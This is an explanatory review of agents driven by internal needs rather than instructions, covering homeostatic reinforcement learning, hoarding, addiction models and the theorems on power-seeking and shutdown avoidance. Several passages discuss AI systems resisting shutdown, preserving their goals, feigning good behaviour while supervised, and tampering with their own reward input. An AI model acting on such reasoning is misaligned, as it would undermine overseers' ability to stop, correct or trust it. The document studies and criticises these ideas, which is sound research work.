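# What goals agents adopt when drives replace instructions

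## Drives, instructions and goals

When someone tells a factory robot to fetch a part from a shelf, that person sets the objective, and the job ends when the part arrives. A second robot has wheels, a camera and a battery, but no assigned job. Its builder programmed in a signal that gets worse as the battery drains, and left the robot to learn what to do about it. After some weeks, the robot may make regular trips to the charging dock, park there permanently, or push other robots off it, although nobody told it to do any of these things.

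Researchers have built agents that have drives instead of instructions in robotics, artificial life simulations and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error), and more recently have built them from language models. Because such an agent has no assigned task, the people who build and run it have to find out what it pursues, and whether that includes stockpiling resources, staying in operation no matter what, or obstructing anyone who wants to switch it off.

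### From drive to goal

An *instruction* is a task or objective that someone gives an agent from outside. A *drive* is a built-in signal that makes some internal or perceived conditions better than others for the agent, without naming a task. In a learning agent, either can take the form of *reward*, the number that training pushes the agent to maximise over time. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) sets out the standard formulation, in which the agent maximises the expected sum of γ^t · r_t. Here r_t is the reward at time step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is near 0, the battery robot learns only what raises its charge in the next moment. Storing or guarding anything makes sense only when γ is near 1, because the robot can then learn to accept a loss now in return for charge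 later.

A *goal* is an outcome the agent steers towards across changed circumstances. Observers test for one by changing the circumstances and watching the agent's behaviour. If the robot's usual corridor to the dock is blocked and it finds another way round, reaching the dock is a goal, but if it keeps driving into the barrier, it had only a habit. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* discusses a machine that observers describe as trying to minimise the colour blue, and argues that the error began with that description, because the robot is not maximising or minimising anything. An *instrumental goal* is an outcome an agent pursues because it helps to reach something else.

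A designer who writes a drive has therefore not chosen the agent's goals. "Low charge is bad" fits the commuting robot, the parked robot and the shoving robot equally well. Which of them appears depends on where the docks are, whether other robots compete for them and how far ahead the robot learns to look. Even a reward for a definite task leaves the agent's goals partly open. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, the agent collected them and ignored the chests. A drive leaves the goals more open still, because it doesn't refer to any object in the world.

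### Three kinds of design

Homeostatic agents are built to keep internal variables, such as energy or temperature, near values that let them continue functioning. The value at which a need is fully met is its *set point*. Agents that learn usually earn reward for moving a variable closer to its set point. Beyond the set point, more of the resource brings no benefit and may do harm, so such an agent seems to have little reason to stockpile unless it expects a shortage.

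Intrinsically motivated agents earn a reward computed from their own learning, prediction or influence rather than from success at a task. Aubret and colleagues compare them to a student who does mathematics homework out of interest rather than for the grade. They also warn against confusing *intrinsic* with *internal*. A robot's battery gauge is internal but not intrinsic, because its meaning is fixed in advance, whereas an intrinsic reward depends on comparing pieces of information, whatever they are about. Curiosity is the familiar example. Another is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's possible actions can affect what it will later perceive.

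In the third kind of design, the designers build a world with *selection pressure* instead of writing a reward, and see what remains. Selection pressure means conditions under which some variants persist or multiply more than others. The classic case is programs that copy themselves in a shared computer memory. Some of these worlds are open-ended systems, which have no final objective and keep producing new behaviours or structures. Designers can also put language-model agents under such pressure. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) describe the usual construction, in which a program runs a language model in a loop and gives it the user's prompt, the latest observation and a summary of earlier steps each time. The prompt makes these agents harder to classify, because one careless sentence in it can act as an instruction the experimenters didn't intend.

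### Five behaviours and how to check for them

Vague terms make it easy to call all of an agent's behaviour sinister, or none of it. Each definition below therefore comes with one observation that would be evidence that the term applies and one that would be evidence against.

| Behaviour | Definition | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | Acquiring or holding more of a resource than present need calls for | Collecting continues past the set point, and grows when supply becomes uncertain | Collecting stops once the agent has met its need |
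| Self-preservation | Acting to avoid one's own ending or disablement | The agent gives up reward, or takes a longer route, to escape a threat, including a new kind of threat | The agent behaves the same with the threat present and absent |
| Self-repair | Restoring one's own functioning after damage | An experimenter breaks something, and the agent's own actions bring the function back | The agent only dodges damage or refuels, or an outside process resets it |
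| Environment control | Changing the surroundings or other agents so that later outcomes are easier to secure | The change lasts and the agent later profits from it | The change is a by-product that makes nothing easier for the agent |
| Controllability | How reliably people can stop, correct or redirect an agent | Stops and corrections work on repeated trials, also when the drive is far from satisfied | The agent evades, delays or undoes them |

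Recharging is weak evidence that a robot has self-preservation as an instrumental goal. A robot that docks whenever its charge signal worsens avoids being disabled, but the signal alone explains this behavior. Avoiding a danger that the drive does not register, such as a staircase, is better evidence. If a robot with only a battery signal learns to keep away from stairs because it could not charge after a fall, self-preservation has become an instrumental goal.

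Repair and protection are also easy to confuse. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) lists precautions to expect from capable systems: redundant storage with error detection, copies spread over several locations, and defences against intrusion. Most of these limit damage before it happens. Self-repair would mean using a good copy to rebuild a corrupted file, not just keeping the copy. If nobody has tried to stop an agent, its behaviour gives no evidence of whether it can be controlled.

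An agent's stated reasons are weak evidence in any of these checks. Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that the reasoning a language-model agent writes down is itself a prediction of what text is likely to come next. Human writing is full of characters who fear death, so a sentence about wanting to survive may come from the training text and have no connection with what the agent then does. An agent could also leave out a goal it does have. Thorstad remarks that a system that aimed to disempower people would gain little by announcing the plan. Yet Thorstad relies on stated reasons elsewhere in the same paper. When asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up cancer research, the language model GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral grounds. That is good evidence that the model can recognise the objection, but much weaker evidence of how it would act if it had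 a laboratory.

### Why theorists expect common patterns

Although goals depend heavily on circumstances, different agents may still adopt some of the same ones. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008, makes the best-known argument for this. Omohundro used "drives" for tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In the vocabulary above, those are instrumental goals, since nobody builds them in.

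*AGI-08 Talk* (2009) considers a chess-playing robot that chooses actions by their effect on future chess. It can't play once it is switched off, so it will act to prevent that. It also has reason to protect its goals from change, because less chess would be played if someone altered it to care about something else. And it has reason to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, which help with almost any goal, without any built-in concern for who loses them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the self-protection argument to a single sentence and reported that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it.

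The argument assumes a system that can foresee the effects of its actions and, as Omohundro explicitly stated, has goals about outcomes in the world. If the designer of a chess robot defines success as a large number in the register that counts won games, the robot can raise the number without playing chess. A battery drive has the same weakness, because a robot could raise the gauge reading without charging the battery.

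Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*, in the 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom argues that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom later listed self-preservation, preservation of one's goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources among these aims. A companion thesis, orthogonality, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If intelligence does not reveal an agent's final goals, an outsider may be able to predict only the intermediate ones.

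Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this into mathematics. They modelled a world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from state to state and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. They then defined the power of a state s as an average, over many possible reward functions R, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

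POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the best policy starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1.

A small decision tree shows why the optimal choice tends to be the one that leaves an agent with more power. At a fork, the left branch ends immediately in outcome A, while the right branch leads to a later choice among B, C and D. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, going left is optimal only when A is best, which is one case in four. Going right is optimal in the other three.

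The general proof works by swapping values. If an assignment of values makes A the best outcome, exchanging A's value with that of B, C or D means the agent should go right instead. Each assignment that favours the closed branch therefore has three counterparts that favour the open one. The open branch also offers more on average. If the values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best outcome averages 1/2 on the left and 3/4 on the right.

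Shutdown is typically a single state that an agent cannot leave, while an agent that keeps running can end up in many different states. Turner and colleagues proved that in such worlds, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown when the agent maximises average reward over the long run. "Most" means that for any reward function, at least half of the ways of shuffling its values among the states make avoiding shutdown optimal. In Pac-Man, their example, getting caught by a ghost leads to one frozen final screen, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of long-run possibilities. Most reward functions therefore make staying alive optimal, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

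The proof covers survival and keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents will also accumulate resources at the expense of others, which is closer to hoarding and environment control.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

The main objection is that these results are about optimal policies, and nobody trains optimal policies in a complicated world. An agent also doesn't necessarily come to pursue the reward used to train it. Turner has been a leading critic on this point. In May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's own informal presentation of the result. The note describes it as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Turner's complaint was that it gave an unrealistic picture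 of what reward functions do in training.

One reply drops the assumption of optimality. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) considered a range of decision procedures, including optimal, learned and random ones, and found that many are *retargetable*. In the small tree, a procedure is retargetable if swapping the values of A and B can make it turn right instead of left. Even a clumsy learner can be retargetable. The argument doesn't apply to a machine that turns left whatever the values are, because that machine isn't retargetable.

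Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, addressed the other half of the objection, that training shapes goals rather than drawing them at random from all possible ones. They considered every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

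Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation, from which it cannot reach any state it saw in training, and offered it a shutdown action. Training did not determine the values of the states it can reach from there, so the swapping argument applies again. If there are n states that the agent can reach and keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training lead it to avoid shutdown. For n = 3, this fraction is 3 in 4, as in the small tree.

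The result rests on assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list: the agent learns a goal at all, that goal is drawn at random from the compatible ones, the world is finite, the discount factor is high, the new situation is cut off from the old ones, and no reward is negative. The last assumption is easy to overlook but matters a great deal for drives, because a designer can write a need as a penalty, such as a negative reward for every moment of low charge. If the penalties go on long enough, an ending that stops them scores better than carrying on, and the same mathematics then favors shutdown.

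A third reply is that training could strengthen misaligned goals. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a policy with broad, misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it predicted that supervisors would penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, so training would reinforce those goals. This explains how such goals could outlast training once an agent has them, but gives no reason to think a battery signal would produce them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats power-seeking as proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are possible, but leaves open the empirical question of whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.

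Some philosophers accept the theorems but doubt the conclusions people draw from them. Bostrom's formulation moves from "useful to have" to "likely to be pursued", and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that a billion dollars would be useful to almost anyone, though few people find the attempt worth the time and risk. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires and asks which choices those desires would favour. Gallow finds that they would be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping the agent's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

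The last of these is different from self-preservation, as an example from Gallow shows. An agent can choose either a safe option that ends the game or a round of Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible later choices, so random desires tend to favour playing. An experimenter who sees an agent keep its options open therefore has to test separately whether it protects itself.

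Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, using finite decision trees like the one above with arbitrary values for the final outcomes. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of options when the agent's final goals are unknown. The prediction is more precise for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, but few agents mainly concerned with a battery have that chance.

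Thorstad criticises the way the theorem counts outcomes. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave, each an idle internal process such as counting sheep. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland. In the small tree, splitting A into ten slightly different ways of being switched off makes the closed branch optimal in 10 cases of 13. Either agents really would enter Dreamland, and the danger has an easy remedy, or a sensible agent would treat the ten variants as one, and the number of outcomes was never a good guide to behaviour.

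Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. This seems right, and it matters for agents with drives because their designers know part of what the agents value. Suppose the left branch of the tree leads to a permanent place on the charging dock, and the right branch leads to a choice of three errands that drain the battery. A robot whose only drive is a full battery goes left every time, although three quarters of the possible rankings of these four outcomes would send it right. If the only working dock were at the end of the right branch instead, the same robot would go right every time.

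## Machines and learning agents that keep internal variables in range

### Ashby's homeostat and Walter's tortoises

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished one of the earliest homeostatic machines, which he called the homeostat. It consisted of four identical units, each with a pivoting magnet on top that moved a needle. The needle's position determined the current that the unit sent to itself and the other three, so each needle affected all the others. Ashby treated the four needle positions as the machine's *essential variables*, the ones that must stay within limits for a system to survive.

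Ordinary feedback held the needles near the centre of their scales if the connections were suitable, but otherwise the needles drove each other to the ends. Ashby therefore added a relay and a switch with 25 positions to each unit. When a unit's needle went beyond its limit, the relay advanced the switch one position at a time until the needle came back. Each position changed the strength and direction of an incoming current, using values that Ashby had chosen at random. The four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 sets of connections, and the machine tried one after another until it reached one that kept all four needles in range.

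In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby described the results of deliberately interfering with the machine. In one demonstration, Ashby reversed a connection, so that a current that had pushed a needle towards the centre now pushed it away. The needle ran to its limit, the switch advanced, and the machine settled on new connections that compensated for the reversed one. In another, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, forcing them to move together, and the machine found a setting that worked under this constraint too. An experimenter's interference, a broken wire and a jolt to the table all affected the switches only by pushing a needle out of range.

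This meets the test for self-repair and gives a first answer about controllability. If a person rewires the homeostat, the change stands as long as the needles stay in range. When a needle leaves its range, the machine keeps altering itself until the needle returns, and it may cancel the person's correction in the process, even though it has no goal concerning the person. Pulling the plug stops the machine without resistance, because the relays also need current.

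The homeostat kept no record of what had worked, so it had to search blindly again whenever a disturbance came back. The number of tries such a search needs rises steeply with the number of units. If each unit has a one in two chance of landing on a good setting and all must be right at the same moment, four units need about 16 tries on average and twenty need about a million.

In the late 1940s, Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built small three-wheeled robots called "tortoises" that were wired to recharge themselves, so they didn't have to search for a solution. Each had a light sensor and a touch sensor. A tortoise with a full battery approached moderate light and turned away from glare. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive, and the bright lamp in the tortoise's hutch no longer repelled it. It then drove in and touched the charging contacts. Once it had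 recharged, the glare repelled it again and it left. The robot recharged reliably only in a room where the brightest lamp hung over the charger.

### Reward as relief

A learning agent can find out which actions meet its needs if its designer turns those needs into a reward. The computational neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin worked out the standard way to do this as a theory of animal behaviour. Their 2011 paper, *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, started from a gap between two older theories. Feedback models explained when an animal should be motivated to eat, but not how it learns the series of actions that leads to food. Reinforcement learning explained how it learns those actions, but took the reward as given.

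They describe the agent's internal state as a list of numbers H = (h₁, h₂, …), such as energy, water and temperature, and the set points as a second list, H*. The drive d is the distance between the two:

d(H) = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = d(before) − d(after)

The agent therefore receives a negative reward for actions that move it away from its set point, such as eating when it is already full.

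The exponents n and m shape the agent's preferences. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, the fuller 2014 version of Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper, requires n > m > 1. (The 2011 paper has m > n > 2, which must be a slip, since it would make a meal worth less to a hungrier animal.) With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the shortfall. One unit of food is then worth 25 − 16 = 9 to an agent 5 units short, and 4 − 1 = 3 to an agent 2 units short. If the second agent also lacks 3 units of water, the same food is worth only about 0.8, because thirst now accounts for most of the drive. Keramati and Gutkin cite animal experiments with the same pattern, in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

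The agent also avoids gambles. Suppose it is 4 units short and can have either 2 units for certain or a coin toss between 4 units and nothing. The certain option reduces the drive from 16 to 4, a reward of 12. The coin toss gives a reward of 16 half the time, or 8 on average. By contrast, the agents with random desires that Gallow discussed tended to accept a round of Russian roulette for the sake of later choices.

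The main result is that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its needs as close to the set point as possible. Let d₀ be the drive at the start and d₁, d₂, … the drive after each step, on a path that ends at the set point, where the drive is zero. The discounted sum of rewards is

(d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice, once as a loss and once, a step later and multiplied by γ, as a gain. Collecting the terms gives

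discounted reward = d₀ − (1 − γ) × (d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

The agent cannot change d₀, so it can raise the total only by reducing the discounted sum of later deviations. With γ = 0.9, the total is 3.71 for a direct path on which the drive goes 4, 2, 1, 0, and 3.13 for a detour on which it goes 4, 6, 3, 0. The formula needs a correction if the path stops short of the set point, as when someone switches the agent off while it is still hungry.

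If γ is exactly 1, the second term vanishes and both paths earn 4. An undiscounted agent is indifferent between walking straight to food and nearly starving first, because the larger reward for eating at the end exactly offsets the penalty for getting hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk between two fixed points, where the net change in height is the same on every route. They conclude that internal stability requires discounting. One of the journal's reviewers found the argument bizarre, since an animal whose body temperature reaches 45°C can't recover, and thought it more plausible that animals discount the future because it is hard to predict. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation but kept the mathematical point. Another reviewer remarked that the theory is partly circular, because Keramati and Gutkin chose a definition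 of drive that makes reward and stability coincide. This is less of a problem for artificial agents, since a designer can adopt that definition.

The formula also shows that no sequence of actions can earn more than d₀. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) contrasts this with "farming", in which an agent repeats a rewarding cycle such as dropping a key and picking it up again. A drive-reduction agent can't farm reward by getting hungry and then eating. If its drive rises from 0 to 5 and it then eats until the drive returns to 0, it earns −5 and then 0.9 × 5, a net loss of 0.5. It can still cheat by altering the need reading itself. An action that set the measured drive to zero this way would earn the full d₀ at once. *Satisfied, Not Solving* studies this kind of tampering, which leaves the reward function intact but corrupts its input.

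The 45°C objection also raises the question of how an agent could learn to avoid fatal states without visiting them. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that knew nothing at first and could move their internal state up or down one unit at a time. An agent that is still guessing rarely takes many steps in the same direction (the chance of five in a row is about 3%), and every step away from the set point brings a punishment that makes another less likely. One agent that started 30 units from its set point never went beyond 40 in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents followed for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61.

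This behavior is weaker than the self-preservation it resembles. Nothing in the simulation was fatal, and a fatal limit at 50 would have killed at least one of the 100,000. The agents also avoided danger only because it changed the internal variable they monitored, one step at a time, and a robot that monitors only its battery would get no such warning of a staircase.

### Why an agent that can be satisfied still stores food

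When supplies are nearby, a drive-reduction agent stops consuming when it reaches its set point. Keramati and Gutkin simulated thirsty agents that could press a key for water. The agents pressed more often as they learned what the key did, then less often as their water level approached the set point, because another drink would have overshot it.

A robot's battery drains even while the robot stands still. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) extends the theory to agents whose internal state changes continuously, so they must keep acting to hold it steady. Such agents also have to account for distance. Suppose an agent has an energy set point of 10 and loses 1 unit per step. It must travel 6 steps without finding food, but can eat as much as it likes before it leaves. If the drive is the absolute difference between the agent's energy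 and 10, the total deviation over the trip depends on its energy at departure as follows.

| Level on leaving | Deviation at departure and after each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 21 |
| 11 | 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 16 |
| 12 | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 13 |
| 13 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 12 |
| 14 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 13 |
| 16 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 21 |

The agent does best to overeat by 3 units, half of what it will use on the trip. Overeating by the full 6 units is as bad as not overeating at all. So an agent that can fully meet its need will still hoard, but only up to a limit that depends on the expected shortage. If half of the trips last 12 steps instead of 6, the best level to leave with rises to 14 or 15.

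It also depends on the discount factor, because the discomfort of overeating comes first and the benefit later. With γ = 0.9 the agent should leave at 12, but with γ = 0.5 it should leave at 10, with no reserve. An observer who tests only short-sighted agents could wrongly conclude that homeostatic drives never lead to storing.

The limit exists only because the agent stores food inside its body, where an excess counts as a deviation. If it could keep food in a cupboard, the size of the pile would not be an internal variable, so the drive would not penalise an excess. Only the effort of collecting would limit the pile. Someone who wants a homeostatic robot to stop hoarding batteries therefore can't rely on its set point for charge, and would need to penalise the stock itself in some way.

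A reserve is worth even more if running low makes an agent less capable. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which reports experiments on linking agents to each other's needs, calls a body *vulnerable* when its internal state affects its ability to look after itself. For example, a robot whose motors slow down at low charge takes longer to reach its dock the later it sets out.

### Acting before the need arises

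Shivering before the cold arrives follows the same logic as eating before a trip. Keramati and Gutkin considered an animal that hears a signal, can warm itself by k degrees, and then enters a cold place that lowers its temperature by l degrees. They proved that when the discount factor γ is close to but below 1, the best choice is k = l/2. Suppose the cold will take 4 degrees and the drive is the squared deviation. If the animal does nothing, its drive rises to 16 in the cold. If it first warms itself by 2 degrees, its drive is 4 before the cold and 4 during it. With γ = 1, the total reward is zero however much the animal shivers, so it has no reason to prepare. Keramati and Gutkin predict that a drug that makes animals value the future more should also make them prepare more.

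The 2014 paper checks the idea against an animal experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham. Each day, the animals received a distinctive cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature was clear on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 500 agents that could respond to the cue by warming up or do nothing. The agents learned to warm up, and their temperature also rose above normal when the cue came without ethanol.

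The overheating shows that the animals were responding to a prediction, since a thermostat would have waited for the temperature to fall. The overheating doesn't show that they had a plan, since the simulated agents had only learned that one response to the cue led to less punishment over the following day. Movement away from a set point is therefore poor evidence of a fault. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives fever as another example, in which the body tolerates a larger temperature error for a while to clear an infection sooner.

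### What trained agents have learned to do

Those simulations involved one or two internal variables and a handful of actions. Naoto Yoshida, a robotics researcher, has spent much of the past decade using the same kind of reward to train neural networks in richer worlds. Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, trained agents on a single internal reward, without giving them points for eating or telling them which objects were poisonous. The agents learned to eat food and avoid poison, in some cases from visual input.

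Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, moved on to simulated bodies with continuous control of their movements, and called the result a "neural homeostat". The agents had to learn how to move, and they did so because they needed to reach food. The researchers also compared several ways of turning needs into rewards, and rewarding the fall in drive worked best. In theory, a simple penalty for each moment of deviation makes the same behaviour optimal, so the advantage is probably that an imperfect learner finds that behaviour more easily. Rewarding the fall in drive gives the agent immediate feedback that its last action helped, whereas a penalty stays negative until the need has gone. The choice of reward also affects how the agent values being switched off.

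Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*, built two benchmark environments and analysed how trained agents behaved in them. The agents changed their behaviour according to their internal state, so a hungry agent and a full one could act differently in the same surroundings. When the researchers added vision, the agent's network came to respond most strongly to the parts of the scene that mattered for its survival. Because behaviour depends on internal state, testing such an agent only when it is well supplied reveals little about what it will do when its supplies are running out.

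Agents show the widest range of behaviour in Crafter, a simplified survival game in the style of Minecraft. According to *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, agents with only homeostatic rewards learned to forage, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters. Building a shelter is environment control as defined earlier, because the shelter lasts and makes later survival easier. Attacking enemies changes what other agents can do. The reward includes neither behaviour, so this is fairly good evidence that control over the surroundings can arise as an instrumental goal from bodily needs alone. However, Crafter favours this result because it contains harmful enemies and materials that keep them out. A stronger test would remove the enemies and see whether the agents stopped building.

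A designer can also make safety a need of its own. *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* describes an artificial agent modelled on desert lizards that balances temperature, energy, hydration, security and mating. In one version, the researchers gave security priority over every other need, which produced a "cautious" agent. Because self-preservation is built into this agent as a drive, its avoidance of danger is not evidence about instrumental goals. The Crafter agents, by contrast, had to learn any protective behaviour as a means to something else.

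An agent designed to stay alive can still fail to meet its needs. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid world in which an agent has to satisfy four bodily needs and has a limited capacity for sensing them. One version spread this capacity evenly, and another concentrated it on the most pressing need. Across 11 layouts, survival during learning was 0.199 for the first version and 0.414 for the second, still far short of full survival. Withholding the sharper signal from the agent's planning removed about half of the gain.

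The clearest demonstration of storing resources is in *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (Ciceri, Kelemen and Sprekeler, 2025). The agent has several internal variables that decay over time, and it must replenish each at a different place. It minimises a combination of the deviations from its set points and the effort of moving. When resources were sparse, the agent stocked up on one before looking for the others. Its behaviour consisted of a few simple routines, one for each need, and its internal state determined which one it followed.

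Some of these results describe ideal behaviour, because Ciceri and colleagues calculated the best policy directly in one-dimensional worlds. In two-dimensional worlds, they evolved neural networks to find good policies. The gap between optimal and trained agents therefore remains, but it matters less for storing food than for avoiding shutdown, because storing food is rewarded quickly and often, giving a learning agent many chances to discover it.

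Ciceri and colleagues also found that behaviour could switch abruptly when they changed a set point, even though the environment stayed the same. A made-up example shows how this can happen. An agent can stay at a puddle, which keeps its water level at 5, or travel to a lake, which would meet its need for water completely but leave other needs unmet by a total of 25. Over ten steps at the puddle, the total water shortfall is 20 if the set point is 7, and 30 if it is 8. An agent that minimises its total unmet need would therefore stay at the puddle when the set point is 7 and leave for the lake when it is 8. Because a small change to a set point can have either no visible effect or a very large one, people who want to redirect an agent this way would have to test each new value, and couldn't safely extrapolate from the last one.

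### Overeating and addiction

An *eLife* editor objected to Keramati and Gutkin's theory because people and many animals plainly violate homeostasis, for example by overeating and taking drugs. Keramati and Gutkin responded in a revised paper by adding a section on overeating and a sketch of how to treat addiction. Their answers matter for artificial agents because they identify ways a drive with a set point can stop limiting consumption.

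An agent that seeks reward can fail to keep its body stable if it misestimates what will meet its needs. Food takes hours to digest, so an animal can't wait for its blood sugar to rise before it learns that eating helped. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it estimates the reward from the taste, which predicts what the food will do. This explains why thirsty animals in an experiment by McFarland learned to peck a key for water by mouth but not for the same amount delivered directly to the stomach. It also explains the appeal of saccharine, which tastes as if it would meet a need but doesn't. The proof that reward-seeking keeps the body stable holds only if the estimate is right on average.

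Overeating needs a further assumption. Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, whatever the agent's internal state:

r = d(before) − d(after) + T

Simulated agents started 50 units below the set point. Those with ordinary food settled at the set point, while those with tasty food of the same nutritional value settled above it and ate more in total. If the drive is the squared deviation from the set point and each portion supplies K units, adding a taste bonus of T per portion has exactly the same effect on the agent's choices as raising the set point by T/(2K). For example, a bonus of 4 on portions of 1 unit is equivalent to raising the set point by 2 units.

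The bonus also removes the ceiling on total reward. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting drive, minus the final drive, plus T for every portion eaten. An agent could gain by burning off energy to eat again, which is the farming that the pure drive-reduction reward rules out. Designers may well add such a term without thinking of it as a bonus. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, for example, suggests combining homeostatic rewards with curiosity to improve exploration. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves the agent without a point of satiation.

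To model addiction, Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) needed a set point that moves. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* assumes that cocaine quickly raises an internal variable, probably the background level of dopamine in part of the brain, and so brings it closer to its set point. Each dose also raises the set point slightly, so the drug increases the same need it relieves. The set point falls back slowly during abstinence.

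The model reproduces a well-known experiment on rats. Rats that could give themselves cocaine for one hour a day kept their intake low and stable. Rats with six hours a day took more and more, until their intake was 200% above that of the first group. In the simulation, the set point recovers in the 23 hours after a one-hour session, but not in the 18 hours after a six-hour one. Maintaining the higher set point then takes more cocaine, partly because the body clears the drug faster at high concentrations.

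This only partly answers the editor. The theory is hard to refute because it can be adjusted with a bonus for one exception and a moving set point for another, and one of the *eLife* reviewers had doubted that it was testable at all. The addiction model is less open to this objection than the account of overeating. Keramati and colleagues used a single set of parameter values for all their simulations, and new experiments on rats confirmed a prediction about how the animals regulate their intake.

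They also argue that addicted animals act on a plan to meet an enlarged need, not out of habit. They cite the way rats space their doses as evidence. Their model also has to account for rats that cut back when each dose came with an electric shock. Even rats whose intake had escalated did so within the first 45-minute session. A much stronger drive had not made these animals unresponsive to correction, at least while the punishment lasted.

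Limiting the supply worked more slowly. When rats with an escalated intake went back to one hour of access a day, their consumption declined gradually, and in the simulation five weeks of limited access did not bring the set point all the way down. The model also has a threshold at about three hours a day, where the set point falls between sessions exactly as much as it rises during them. Three hours of access would therefore not start an escalation in a new animal, but would keep an already escalated intake high indefinitely.

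## An agent rewarded for keeping its options open

Empowerment rewards an agent for being where its actions could make a large difference to what it perceives later, whether or not it ever takes those actions. Unlike hunger or thirst, it has no set point. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without comparing whole lives with and without a corkscrew. They would also rather be rich than poor and free than imprisoned. Salge and colleagues suggest that all these choices reflect a general preference for being prepared.

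### Control measured in bits

The measure itself dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treated an agent's actions as messages it sends into the world and its later perceptions as the messages it gets back. Engineers call the most information a channel can reliably carry its capacity. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to perceptions:

E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

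A is a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent's sensors register after the last one. The entropy H(S) measures, in bits, how uncertain S is to someone who doesn't know the actions, and H(S | A) measures how uncertain it is to someone who does. The difference between them measures how much the actions determine S. Empowerment is the maximum of this difference over all the ways of choosing among action sequences, so it describes what the agent could do from its current state rather than what it usually does.

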